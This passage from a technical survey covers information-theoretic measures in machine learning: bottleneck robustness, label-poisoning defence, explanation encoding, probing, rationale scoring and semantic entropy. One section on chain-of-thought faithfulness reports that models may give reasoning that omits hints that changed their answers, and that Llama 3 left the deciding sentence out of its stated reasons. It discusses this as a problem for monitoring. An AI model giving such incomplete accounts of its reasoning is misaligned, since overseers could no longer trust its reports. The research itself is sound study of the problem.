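These attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the classifier's error fastest. If the error is almost flat around an image, or changes erratically, the gradient may not lead the attack to an adversarial example even when one exists nearby. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation, and it makes a model look more robust than it is.

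Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) checked for this in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. On MNIST, they first used a one-step attack that could change each pixel by half its range. That is enough to turn every image plain grey, so no classifier should do better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The bottleneck models scored higher, so the attack was missing adversarial examples. The researchers then ran a 40-step attack from different random starting points, changing each pixel by at most 0.2. With enough restarts, the bottleneck models' accuracy fell to zero. With a limit of 0.1, they could end up less accurate than the ordinary network.

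On CIFAR-10, some ordinary networks scored above 45.8% on the same kind of 20-step attack that Fischer and Alemi had used, so the attack was unreliable. Korshunova and colleagues replaced it with a combination of stronger attacks, some from the standard test suite AutoAttack. The ordinary networks' accuracy fell to 0%. The accuracy of networks trained with the conditional entropy bottleneck varied widely with the random starting point of training, and the best model reached 15.8%. Even 15.8% may be too high, since the stronger attacks still rely on gradients and the error surface around that model's images was unusually flat.

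Korshunova and colleagues concluded that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence, and called their evidence inconclusive on whether bottlenecks help at all. Their re-test covered only adversarial attacks, so it does not affect Fischer and Alemi's separate finding that bottleneck models made fewer errors on ImageNet photographs with blur, snow and other common corruptions.

A small experiment in the re-test suggests that training may not find the ideal bottleneck. The data have two features. The first ranges from -10 to 10, and its sign always matches the label. The second ranges from -1 to 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only one bit, the sign of the first feature. The trained model used both features, so changing the second by 1 was enough to cause errors.

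### Bottlenecks alongside adversarial training

Since the re-test, much of the work has combined bottlenecks with adversarial training. *IB-RAR* (2023) reports that adding information terms to the training objective makes adversarially trained models more robust. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026), Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues train a small network to imitate larger ones, including an adversarially trained "robust teacher". Their best balanced version reached 84.0% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 51.9% under AutoAttack. An earlier method with only the robust teacher reached 83.3% and 51.8%.

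These levels of robustness are credible, but they are weak evidence that compression makes networks robust. The method's "compression term" is the squared difference between the small network's internal features and the teacher's, and the method does not compute mutual information. The small network also trains on adversarial examples itself. Takahashi and colleagues cite research that attributes robustness to adversarial training and describes imitation as an efficient way to transfer that robustness.

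*MemLoss* (2025), which improves adversarial training by reusing old adversarial examples, gives an example of a model without obvious gradient obfuscation. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000 attack steps. With ten random restarts it was 51.86%, whereas restarts had reduced the MNIST bottleneck models' accuracy to zero.

Penalising information can also coincide with lower robustness. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied face-recognition models with defences against the reconstruction of training images. One defence penalises mutual information between the input and the model's internal features. This defence and two others meant to reduce dependence on the training images made models more vulnerable to adversarial examples. The more a defence hindered reconstruction, the more vulnerable the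 model became. These results do not show that compression itself reduces robustness, because the mutual-information penalty barely changed another measure of dependence in three of the four layers examined.

Other recent work questions the bottleneck as a measure. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), the standard compression term hardly differed between networks that learned normally under weak attacks and networks trained under attacks strong enough to hinder learning. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) finds that the bottleneck is inherently vulnerable to wrong labels in the training data, because it preserves whatever predicts them, and proposes a modified version.

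Recent papers still make the original claim. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) states as background that a lower bottleneck loss indicates "higher robustness", and *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to networks whose units communicate in pulses. Anyone who relies on such a claim should ask for accuracy under AutoAttack with many restarts, both with and without the bottleneck term.

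### FR-Train and corrupted training data

Robustness also covers attacks on the training data. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, address this problem together with fairness, using a mutual-information term for each. Training minimises

prediction error + λ₁ I(A;D) + λ₂ I(V;X,A,L)

The first information term measures the information shared between the sensitive attribute A and the decision D. The second requires a small set of records with trustworthy labels, called the clean validation set. V indicates whether a record comes from that set or from the training data, X is the record's other features, and L is the label for a clean record or the model's prediction for a training record. If the second term is zero, the model's predictions on the training data are indistinguishable from clean labels.

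A separate network, called a discriminator, estimates each term. The fairness discriminator is trained to predict the group from the decision. As with MINE, a weak network makes the estimate too low. The second discriminator is trained to distinguish clean records from training records, and FR-Train also uses its output to give suspicious training records less weight.

Roh and colleagues flipped the labels on 10% of the training data, all for one sex, choosing the flips that would reduce accuracy the most. Fairness in the table is the lower of the two groups' positive-prediction rates divided by the higher, so 1 means parity.

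| Method | COMPAS accuracy, clean and corrupted | COMPAS fairness, corrupted | Adult accuracy, clean and corrupted | Adult fairness, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FR-Train | 67.6%, 67.0% | 0.846 | 82.4%, 80.9% | 0.847 |
| Adversarial debiasing (fairness discriminator only) | 68.0%, 57.0% | 0.813 | 76.7%, 56.3% | 0.755 |
| Label bias correction (reweights records for fairness) | 67.1%, 67.1% | 0.838 | 82.5%, 79.2% | 0.760 |
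| Logistic regression | 67.4%, 63.1% | 0.454 | 84.7%, 81.9% | 0.189 |

A fairness penalty alone can worsen the effect of corrupted labels, because training corrects for the flipped labels as if they were additional bias. FR-Train avoids this on both datasets. But on COMPAS, label bias correction does equally well without clean data, and FR-Train averages only 65.3% accuracy over ten runs.

The mutual-information terms also account for only part of the improvement in robustness. On corrupted COMPAS data, accuracy was 58.0% without the robustness discriminator, 62.4% with the discriminator but no reweighting, and 67.0% with both. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from reweighting, which is not in the formula.

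FR-Train's main practical requirement is a clean validation set. For the real datasets, this set was 5% of the size of the training data. Roh and colleagues paid online workers 3 cents an answer to judge from a person's record whether they had a high income or would reoffend, and combined up to 11 answers for each record. The resulting labels were about as accurate as a logistic regression, which was right 80.4% of the time on Adult and 65.9% on COMPAS. The "clean" labels therefore contained more errors than the corrupted training data, in which 10% of labels were wrong. They still worked almost as well as true labels, presumably because the workers' mistakes were not chosen to mislead the model. But workers may share a prejudice about who will reoffend, and FR-Train would then pull the model towards it.

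FR-Train does not defend against adversarial examples. A developer who reports a low I(V;X,A,L) has shown something about the training data, but not how the model behaves when an attacker later alters an input.

### Averages and the worst nearby input

Mutual information is an average over the inputs that normally occur, while robustness concerns the worst input within a certain distance of each one. Adversarial training targets the second quantity directly, by minimising

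average over x of [ maximum over changes a of size at most ε of loss(x + a, y) ]

The bottleneck objective contains no such maximum and no measure of distance. An altered photograph may be so unlikely to occur naturally that it has almost no weight in I(X;Z). As Korshunova and colleagues point out, the model's decision boundaries can then lie anywhere between the training images, including right next to them.

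Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, construct pairs of networks with identical bottleneck scores and different robustness. In a simpler example, the input is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 for one class and between 0.6 and 1 for the other, and the classes are equally common. One classifier has its threshold at 0.5 and another at 0.4. Both representations contain exactly 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label, which is the best possible result. If an attacker can move the input by 0.08, the first classifier still makes no mistakes, but the second can be made to misclassify every input between 0.32 and 0.4, a fifth of that class.

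Compressing further cannot help, because each representation already contains only the predicted class, which is what the attacker wants to change. Compression could prevent an attack only by removing the model's dependence on easily altered features, and the objective does not identify those features. Under this objective, a feature that predicts the label perfectly is worth keeping even if changing one pixel can reverse it.

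Compressing a network's weights, rather than its representations, can increase its sensitivity to adversarial inputs. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, show that easily compressed weights can concentrate a network's response in a few directions. Suppose a layer stretches its input by a factor of 1 in each of ten directions. If the same total strength (the square root of the sum of squared factors) were concentrated in one direction, the factor there would be √10, or about 3.2. An attacker who found that direction would get about three times the effect from the same size of change. Barsbey and colleagues found that the problem persists under adversarial training.

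One remedy is to penalise the representation's sensitivity to changes in the input. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes a bottleneck with an added penalty on Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution of the representation changes as the input changes. This penalty takes the distance between inputs into account, but it averages over inputs and considers only very small changes. Amjad and Geiger suggest that enforcing the desired properties directly may be better than repairing the bottleneck objective.

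### Infinite information in ordinary networks

The compression term, I(X;Z), may not have a useful value for a network that adds no noise. Suppose the input X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the network computes Z = X/1,000. Anyone who knows Z exactly can multiply it by 1,000 to recover X to any number of decimal places. Each decimal place adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and X has infinitely many of them, so I(X;Z) is infinite. Amjad and Geiger prove that I(X;Z) is also infinite for deterministic networks with continuous inputs and several common types of unit, for almost every setting of the weights.

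With a finite set of inputs, the information is finite but usually stays constant during training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that such networks almost always give different inputs different representations, even if those representations are very close together. If 4,096 equally likely inputs all have different representations, I(X;Z) is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, both before training and throughout it.

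Researchers have nevertheless published values that change during training. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) divides each unit's output into 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1, then computes the mutual information from the intervals. This gives 0 bits for the network that computes X/1,000, because all of its outputs fall into one interval, and log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits for a network that passes X on unchanged. The true value is infinite for both. Goldfeld and colleagues show that such figures measure how tightly the representations cluster, which may be worth knowing but depends on the width of the intervals. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating the true quantity in deterministic networks "problematic, if not futile". *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids the problem by studying networks that store their values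 at low precision, which allows exact calculation.

Adding noise to a unit's output makes the information it carries finite, but how much it carries then depends on the noise level. If the output is Gaussian with variance 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves ½ log₂ 101 = 3.3 bits, and a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves 6.6 bits. Accuracy does not determine which level to use, since networks in Goldfeld and colleagues' tests on MNIST made about 50 errors whether the noise was 0, 0.05 or 0.1. Halving the noise can add as much as one bit per unit, so a layer of 256 units could gain up to 256 bits with no visible effect on the network's predictions.

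The variational bottlenecks add noise during training, so the amounts of information reported for them are finite. But Fischer and Alemi turn the noise off when they test a model, so the network under attack is deterministic and the information limit from training no longer applies. For MNIST, Alemi and colleagues kept the noise on but averaged each prediction over 12 draws of Z. Together, those draws can reveal more about the image than one draw does, and the reported number of bits covers only one.

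## Explanations chosen for the information they carry

Under the European guidelines, explanations should suit their audience, but Kumar and colleagues' interpretability score does not measure whether they do. Other researchers have used mutual information to choose the explanation itself, by showing a person the few parts of an input that carry the most information about the model's output.

### L2X and the ten most informative words

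Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, call their method L2X. It needs no access to the inside of the model it explains. Let X be an input made of many features, such as the words of a film review, and let Y be the model's output. For each input, L2X looks for the set S of k features that will

maximise I(X_S;Y)

where X_S stands for the chosen features and the user sets k. There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to pick ten words from a review of 400, so nobody can try them all. L2X instead trains two neural networks together:

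1. The selector takes in the whole input and gives every feature a weight.
2. L2X draws up to k features at random, favouring those with high weights, and sets all the others to zero. A smooth approximation of this draw allows training to adjust the weights.
3. The approximating model, q, receives what is left and predicts the original model's output.
4. Training adjusts both networks to raise the average of log q(Y|X_S).

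Adding H(Y) to that average gives a variational lower bound on the mutual information. H(Y) depends only on the original model, so it doesn't affect training. Once trained, the selector explains a new input in a single pass, and L2X shows the k features with the largest weights. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that also work with any model, evaluate the original model thousands of times for each input.

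Chen and colleagues tested L2X by giving the original model only the chosen features, with the rest blanked out, and counting how often it repeated its original answer. They also showed the chosen words or sentence to paid online workers, who had to infer whether the review was positive or negative.

| Task | What L2X showed | Original model repeats its answer | People infer the model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
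| Film reviews, word by word | 10 words | Over 90% | 84.4% |
| Film reviews, sentence by sentence | 1 sentence | About 85% | 77.4% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | Not tested |

In an earlier study, people who read whole reviews agreed with the label 83.3% of the time, so ten words seem to work as well as the full text. But some workers found the selected words neutral, and Chen and colleagues put those reviews in neither class. They also report human results only for L2X, so it is unclear whether another method of picking emotional words would have done worse. The film-review models were right about 90% of the time, so a word like "boring" would usually lead a person to the model's answer even if the model had relied on something else.

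### How the choice gives away the answer

The selector in L2X can encode the class in its choice of pixels, even when the values of those pixels carry no information about the class. This flaw is clearest with two equally common classes and one selected pixel. Suppose the images show black shapes on white paper, with white coded as 1 and black as 0, and both top corners are always white. The selector sees the whole image, so it can learn to identify the class and then select the top left pixel for class 0 and the top right pixel for class 1. L2X sets all other pixels to zero, so the approximating model only has to learn that a white dot on the left means class 0 and a white dot on the right means class 1.

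The value of the pixel is always 1, so it carries no information about the class. Its position carries all of it:

I(position;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|position) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The approximating model gives the correct class a probability of 1, so the average of log q is zero, the best possible score. But the explanation is only a white dot in an empty corner, which doesn't help the person who wanted it.

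According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), L2X's objective measures what it should only if the approximating model's predictions match the true class probabilities given the chosen values. This example breaks that condition. A white corner is equally common in both classes, so the true probabilities are 50% each, and the score should be −1 bit.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that methods of this type can always encode the label in their choice of a single feature, provided that the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. The position of one pixel among the 784 in an MNIST image can carry log₂ 784 = 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. When the researchers limited L2X to one pixel per image, its approximating model identified 96.0% of the digits.

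Their test for the problem, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. The positions of the visible features are therefore unrelated to the label, so the evaluator cannot learn a code. They also built a new method, REAL-X, whose selector trains against such a predictor. INVASE in the table is an older method that, like L2X, trains its two networks together.

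| Method | Digits identified by its own predictor | Digits identified by EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, little better than chance. Two radiologists also ranked four methods by whether their selections on 50 X-rays were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X came first with an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

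These results do not overturn the film-review tests, because the original model and the online workers had never learned a code and so could not have read one. But a subtler kind of encoding works on people too.

### Encoding that gets past the repair

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses the example review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector can infer from "not great" that the review is negative, then show the word "terrible" because it is a stronger sign of that. A person who sees "terrible" will guess the sentiment correctly without learning that the word describes the reviewer's day.

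Their definition covers this case and the white dots. An explanation encodes if the fact that the selector chose these features still carries information about the label once one knows the features' values. Let E be 1 if the selector chose this particular set and 0 otherwise. The explanation is free of encoding exactly when

I(E;Y | values shown) = 0

A third kind of encoding comes from features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan the best guide to the patient's risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the troponin level, which is why the scan mattered.

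Puli and colleagues reduce this to three features a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label matches a 90% of the time if c is 1, and matches b 90% of the time if c is 0. An explanation that may show only one feature shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Someone who knows only the value of a should expect the label to match it with probability (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. But whenever the selector shows a, the label matches 90% of the time, so the average score under EVAL-X is

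0.9 log₂ 0.7 + 0.1 log₂ 0.3 = −0.64 bits

An explanation that always shows feature a does not encode, and it scores 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = −0.88 bits. EVAL-X therefore gives the encoding explanation a higher score. Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding explanation can reach the highest EVAL-X score, but when the number of features is limited, often no explanation can reach it.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

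STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E;Y | values shown)

In the example, the information term is H(0.7) − ½H(0.9) − ½H(0.5) = 0.147 bits. With α = 20, as in their experiments, the score drops to −3.6 bits for the encoding explanation and stays at −0.88 bits for the one that always shows a. A score below −H(Y), here −1 bit, is a sign of encoding.

By this test, REAL-X also encodes. In one task, the colour of an image determined which of two animal photographs set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected the photograph that set the label and never the colour. In Jethani and colleagues' synthetic tests, where it could select more features, REAL-X always included the controlling feature, while L2X did so in 24% to 62% of cases. Part of the problem is therefore the demand for very short explanations.

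Language models that explain themselves can make the same omission. Puli and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model to predict the sentiment and list every word it based its prediction on. On more than 70% of the data, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78 nats, far below the threshold of −0.69. Because α is 20, that score implies at most 0.14 nats of dependence, and a fairly small estimation error could change the score substantially, but the omissions are visible in the lists themselves.

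An older test, ROAR, deletes the features that an explanation selects, retrains the model and measures how much its performance drops. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR can give an encoding explanation the top score. *Don't be fooled* (2023) also warns that retrained evaluators can learn labels from the locations of the deleted features. Low scores are doubtful too. Many popular explanation methods scored no better than random on ROAR, but *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) attributes that result mainly to an unrealistic assumption in the test.

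### Counting only what a reader can use

L2X's approximating model could read the code, but the person could not. Mutual information doesn't reflect this difference because its definition places no limit on the reader's ability. Suppose a lender refuses loans for one of four equally common reasons and sends each applicant an encrypted letter giving the reason. Anyone with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so the letter determines the reason, and the mutual information between them is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as for a letter in plain language.

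Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to motivate a different measure, V-information. V is the set of predictors that a reader is able to use. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y|X) for any predictor f in V

and the usable information is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

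where H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader who does not have X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only what an applicant could compute at home, the best prediction is 25% for each reason, with or without the encrypted letter, and the usable information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. Decrypting the letter raises it to 2 bits. The data-processing inequality therefore does not hold for usable information, since processing can create it.

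Usable information also depends on direction. Encrypting a message is easy and recovering it is hard, so the message can carry much more usable information about the encrypted text than the encrypted text carries about the message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the case where V contains only linear predictors, and a representation may hold a lot of information about Y in a form that none of them can use. For the lender who approves only the middle of three age bands, a logistic regression on age cannot extract any of the 0.918 bits that age and approval share.

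Restricting the reader also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically falls as one over the square root of the sample size, as long as the predictors in V are not too flexible and never give extreme probabilities. The ln N limit does not apply, because the measure covers only the information V can extract.

Somebody has to choose V, however, and a result for one choice may not hold for another. On three datasets, Xu and colleagues took representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks and attacked them with other families, which usually extracted more information about the attribute. For an explanation, V should describe its reader, and no neural network is a reliable substitute for that reader.

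### Probing a language model for grammar

The question of who extracts the information also arises when researchers look inside a model. A probe is a classifier that predicts some property, such as each word's part of speech, from a language model's internal representation. If the probe succeeds, a researcher may conclude that the model has learned grammar.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that mutual information cannot support this conclusion. Let T be the grammatical labels, S the sentence and R the representations that BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, computes for its words. R depends only on the sentence, so the data-processing inequality gives I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S). BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different representations, so in principle one can recover the sentence from R, which gives I(T;S)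 ≤ I(T;R). The two quantities are therefore equal, so BERT's representations hold exactly as much information about the grammatical labels as the sentence itself. The same would be true of an untrained network that gave different sentences different representations.

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless trained the strongest probes they could for eleven languages. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same representation in every sentence. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 given BERT's representation and to 0.39 given fastText's.

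BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and fastText left 0.23. The true values cannot be in that order, because BERT's representation also identifies the word. The probes did not extract everything from the available data. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but its advantage never exceeded 12% of the total uncertainty.

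They conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract instead of how much there is, and mention Xu and colleagues' V-information as a possible way to define ease of extraction. V-information makes a probe's simplicity part of what is being measured, since a linear probe measures the information a linear model could use.

### Scoring written reasons

Many people would rather have a reason in words than a list of highlighted ones. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, apply usable information to written explanations, or rationales. They want a score that gives no credit for repeating the question and the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the empty rationale b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluator model, g′, predicts the answer y from b alone. Another,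 g, also gets the real rationale r. The score is

REV = log g(y|r,b) − log g′(y|b)

If g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.4, and g gives it 0.8 with the rationale that cold slows decay, REV is log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. A rationale that supports a different answer gets a negative score.

The main test used common-sense questions and four sources of rationales:

| Source of rationale | Average REV |
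| --- | --- |
| People | 0.79 |
| A model that had the correct answer | 0.78 |
| A model that answered first and explained afterwards | 0.58 |
| A model that explained first and answered afterwards | 0.56 |

Online workers' ratings of rationales for 230 of the questions put the sources in the same order as REV. Two earlier accuracy-based scores reversed the last two sources and were high for empty rationales. But two of the gaps between the sources' REV scores are tiny, so the agreement on order is weaker evidence than it seems.

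The choice of baseline is also a problem. A probability cannot exceed 1, so REV cannot exceed −log g′(y|b), the evaluator's uncertainty about the answer given the empty rationale. But the empty rationale contains the answer, and if the evaluator could always tell which part of it was the answer, REV could not exceed zero. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the empty rationale practically states the label, and even human rationales score only 0.08. Chen, Brahman and colleagues attribute the low scores on this task to formulaic rationales, but both the rationales and the baseline may contribute.

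REV does not indicate whether an answer is right. Of two older language models, GPT-3 answered 77% of the common-sense questions correctly and its rationales scored 0.92 on average, while LaMDA answered 59% correctly and its rationales scored 0.99. Each model's rationales for wrong answers scored about as high as those for right ones. Chen, Brahman and colleagues acknowledge that the score also does not measure whether the rationale is true.

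### Did the model use the reasons it wrote?

GPT-3 and LaMDA wrote those rationales as chains of thought, reasoning that a language model produces before its answer. Developers hope to monitor models by reading such text, which works only if the answer really depends on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain reduces uncertainty about the answer, so I(C;A) is above zero.
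- **Completeness:** the prompt adds little once one has the chain, so I(P;A|C) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** the model relies on the chain and does not answer directly from the prompt.

These conditions are meant to catch cases where a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer but the chain never mentions the hint. Suppose a question has two options, the hint points to each equally often, and the model always gives the hinted answer. Its chain is always the same except for the last line, which is either "so the answer is A" or "so the answer is B". With the last line included, I(C;A) is 1 bit and I(P;A|C) is zero, so the chain looks both sufficient and complete. Without it, the two values swap and both conditions fail. As with L2X's pixel, an explanation can get a perfect score because it contains the answer.

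This is why necessity matters. To establish it, an observer has to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, because reading chains and answers is not enough. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a method that makes a model unlearn individual reasoning steps and tests whether its predictions shift. It also cites an earlier comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that comparison used only one kind of hint on one benchmark. Even a chain that seems faithful can be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor, as Llama 3's lists of words did. How often this happens varies sharply between model families.

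### Transparency to whom?

All these scores describe a system or a text without reference to what anyone wants to know. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, argue instead that transparency is a relation between a system and a person in a given role. The system is transparent to that person to the extent that its structure makes it possible to answer the questions they have a legitimate reason to ask. They apply this to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before using it. A rejected candidate, a recruiter and an auditor have different questions about such a tool, and access to different parts of the process.

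Suppose a tool like this scores 100 applications and a manager interviews the ten best. The candidate in eleventh place asks why she was rejected. L2X could find the ten words in her application that carry the most information about her score. But she was rejected because ten other people scored higher and the manager had only ten places, and neither fact is in her application. If the supplier of the tool holds the scores and the municipality holds only the list of interviews, neither can answer her alone. Brännström and colleagues warn that when a system cannot provide the answer, applying explanation methods to it yields approximations at best and can mislead.

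Their criterion also requires more than a high score. An answer has to settle the question, which in information terms means that what the person can see leaves zero uncertainty about the answer. An explanation that carries 3 bits about the model's output may still leave a 1-bit question completely open, such as whether the tool counted a career break against her.

Brännström and colleagues acknowledge that the account covers whether an answer exists in the system, but not whether the candidate can understand it. A score based on usable information could help with the second question if V described the candidate well.

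Only tests with people can settle whether explanations help them. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a large experiment that included placebo explanations. Explanations that highlighted important features were only marginally useful to people making decisions, and in some cases led to worse decisions. The experiment used a single task, so it does not show that all such explanations are useless, but a high information score is no substitute for a trial of this kind.

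No one in these tests had to contest a decision. The workers in the L2X study inferred a sentiment, the radiologists ranked images, and the workers in the REV study rated rationales. To test contestability, researchers could plant known errors in people's records, such as an income of €3,000 in place of €30,000, and compare how many of the errors people find with and without an explanation. An explanation limited to the k most informative features could do badly on this test, because the wrong entry may not be among them.

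## Entropy over answers as a warning of unreliable language-model output

People who cannot follow how a language model reached an answer may still be able to decide when to rely on it if they are warned about doubtful answers. Such a warning serves the reliability part of technical robustness, which is separate from resistance to adversarial inputs. It also serves autonomy, the principle that people decide what to hand over to machines. The best-known warning of this kind is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*.

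### Ten answers in three groups

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with the random numbers used to generate them. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model may sometimes name the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question from the same model, changing only the random seed.
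2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main tests, judges whether they do.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

If a model's developer does not release probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace p(c). This count-based version worked about as well. For ten answers in groups of 7, 2 and 1, it gives

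0.7 log₂ (1/0.7) + 0.2 log₂ (1/0.2) + 0.1 log₂ (1/0.1) = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.16 bits.

If a model gives ten answers with ten different meanings, the entropy over those meanings is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0, even if they are wrong.

Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can express one idea in many ways. If ten answers all name Paris as the capital of France but each is worded differently, the entropy over exact wordings is 3.32 bits, while the semantic entropy is 0.

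Ten answers are a small sample, however. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its true entropy is 0.47 bits, but all ten samples will agree in about 35% of cases, making the estimated entropy 0.

### The original tests

The main tests used questions from five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Some of the datasets come with source passages, which Farquhar and colleagues withheld because the models made too few errors to study when given them. They tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer is rated more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1.

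| Method | What it uses | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer, with alternatives and solved examples | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | The same answers, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

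These scores cover every kind of error, including misconceptions a model learned from its training data, so semantic entropy would probably score above 0.790 if it were tested on confabulations alone.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy of the answers across the questions. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, although a version of P(True) did slightly better once the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims.

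### Cheaper methods and a possible use in clinics

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation. The system has to generate ten answers and compare each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. If all ten answers differ in meaning, this can take up to 90 comparisons.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024 to get a similar signal from a model's internal state with less computation. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compute a score from a single answer by combining the average and maximum uncertainty over its tokens. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample many answers.

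Other results suggest that the advantage of grouping answers by meaning has shrunk. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 methods on five models, on a scale where 0 means discarding answers at random and 1 means discarding the wrong ones first. On questions with one right answer, semantic entropy scored 0.589 and the plain probability of the answer scored 0.580. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors, including semantic entropy, on 17 datasets that also cover summaries, code and the use of software tools. They found that a detector's effectiveness depends on the task and the model, and that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable score but doesn't reliably improve results.

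*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". This is a proposal rather than evidence from a working clinic. A clinic that adopted it would have to choose a threshold. Suppose the clinic blocks answers when their entropy is above 1.1 bits. If ten answers about a drug dose fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, their entropy is 1.16 bits and they are blocked, although 70% agree on one dose. If the answers split evenly between two doses, their entropy is 1.00 bit and they pass, although neither dose has more than 50% of the answers. As with leaked secrets, average uncertainty and the chance that the best guess is right can rank two cases differently.

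### When the grouping is wrong

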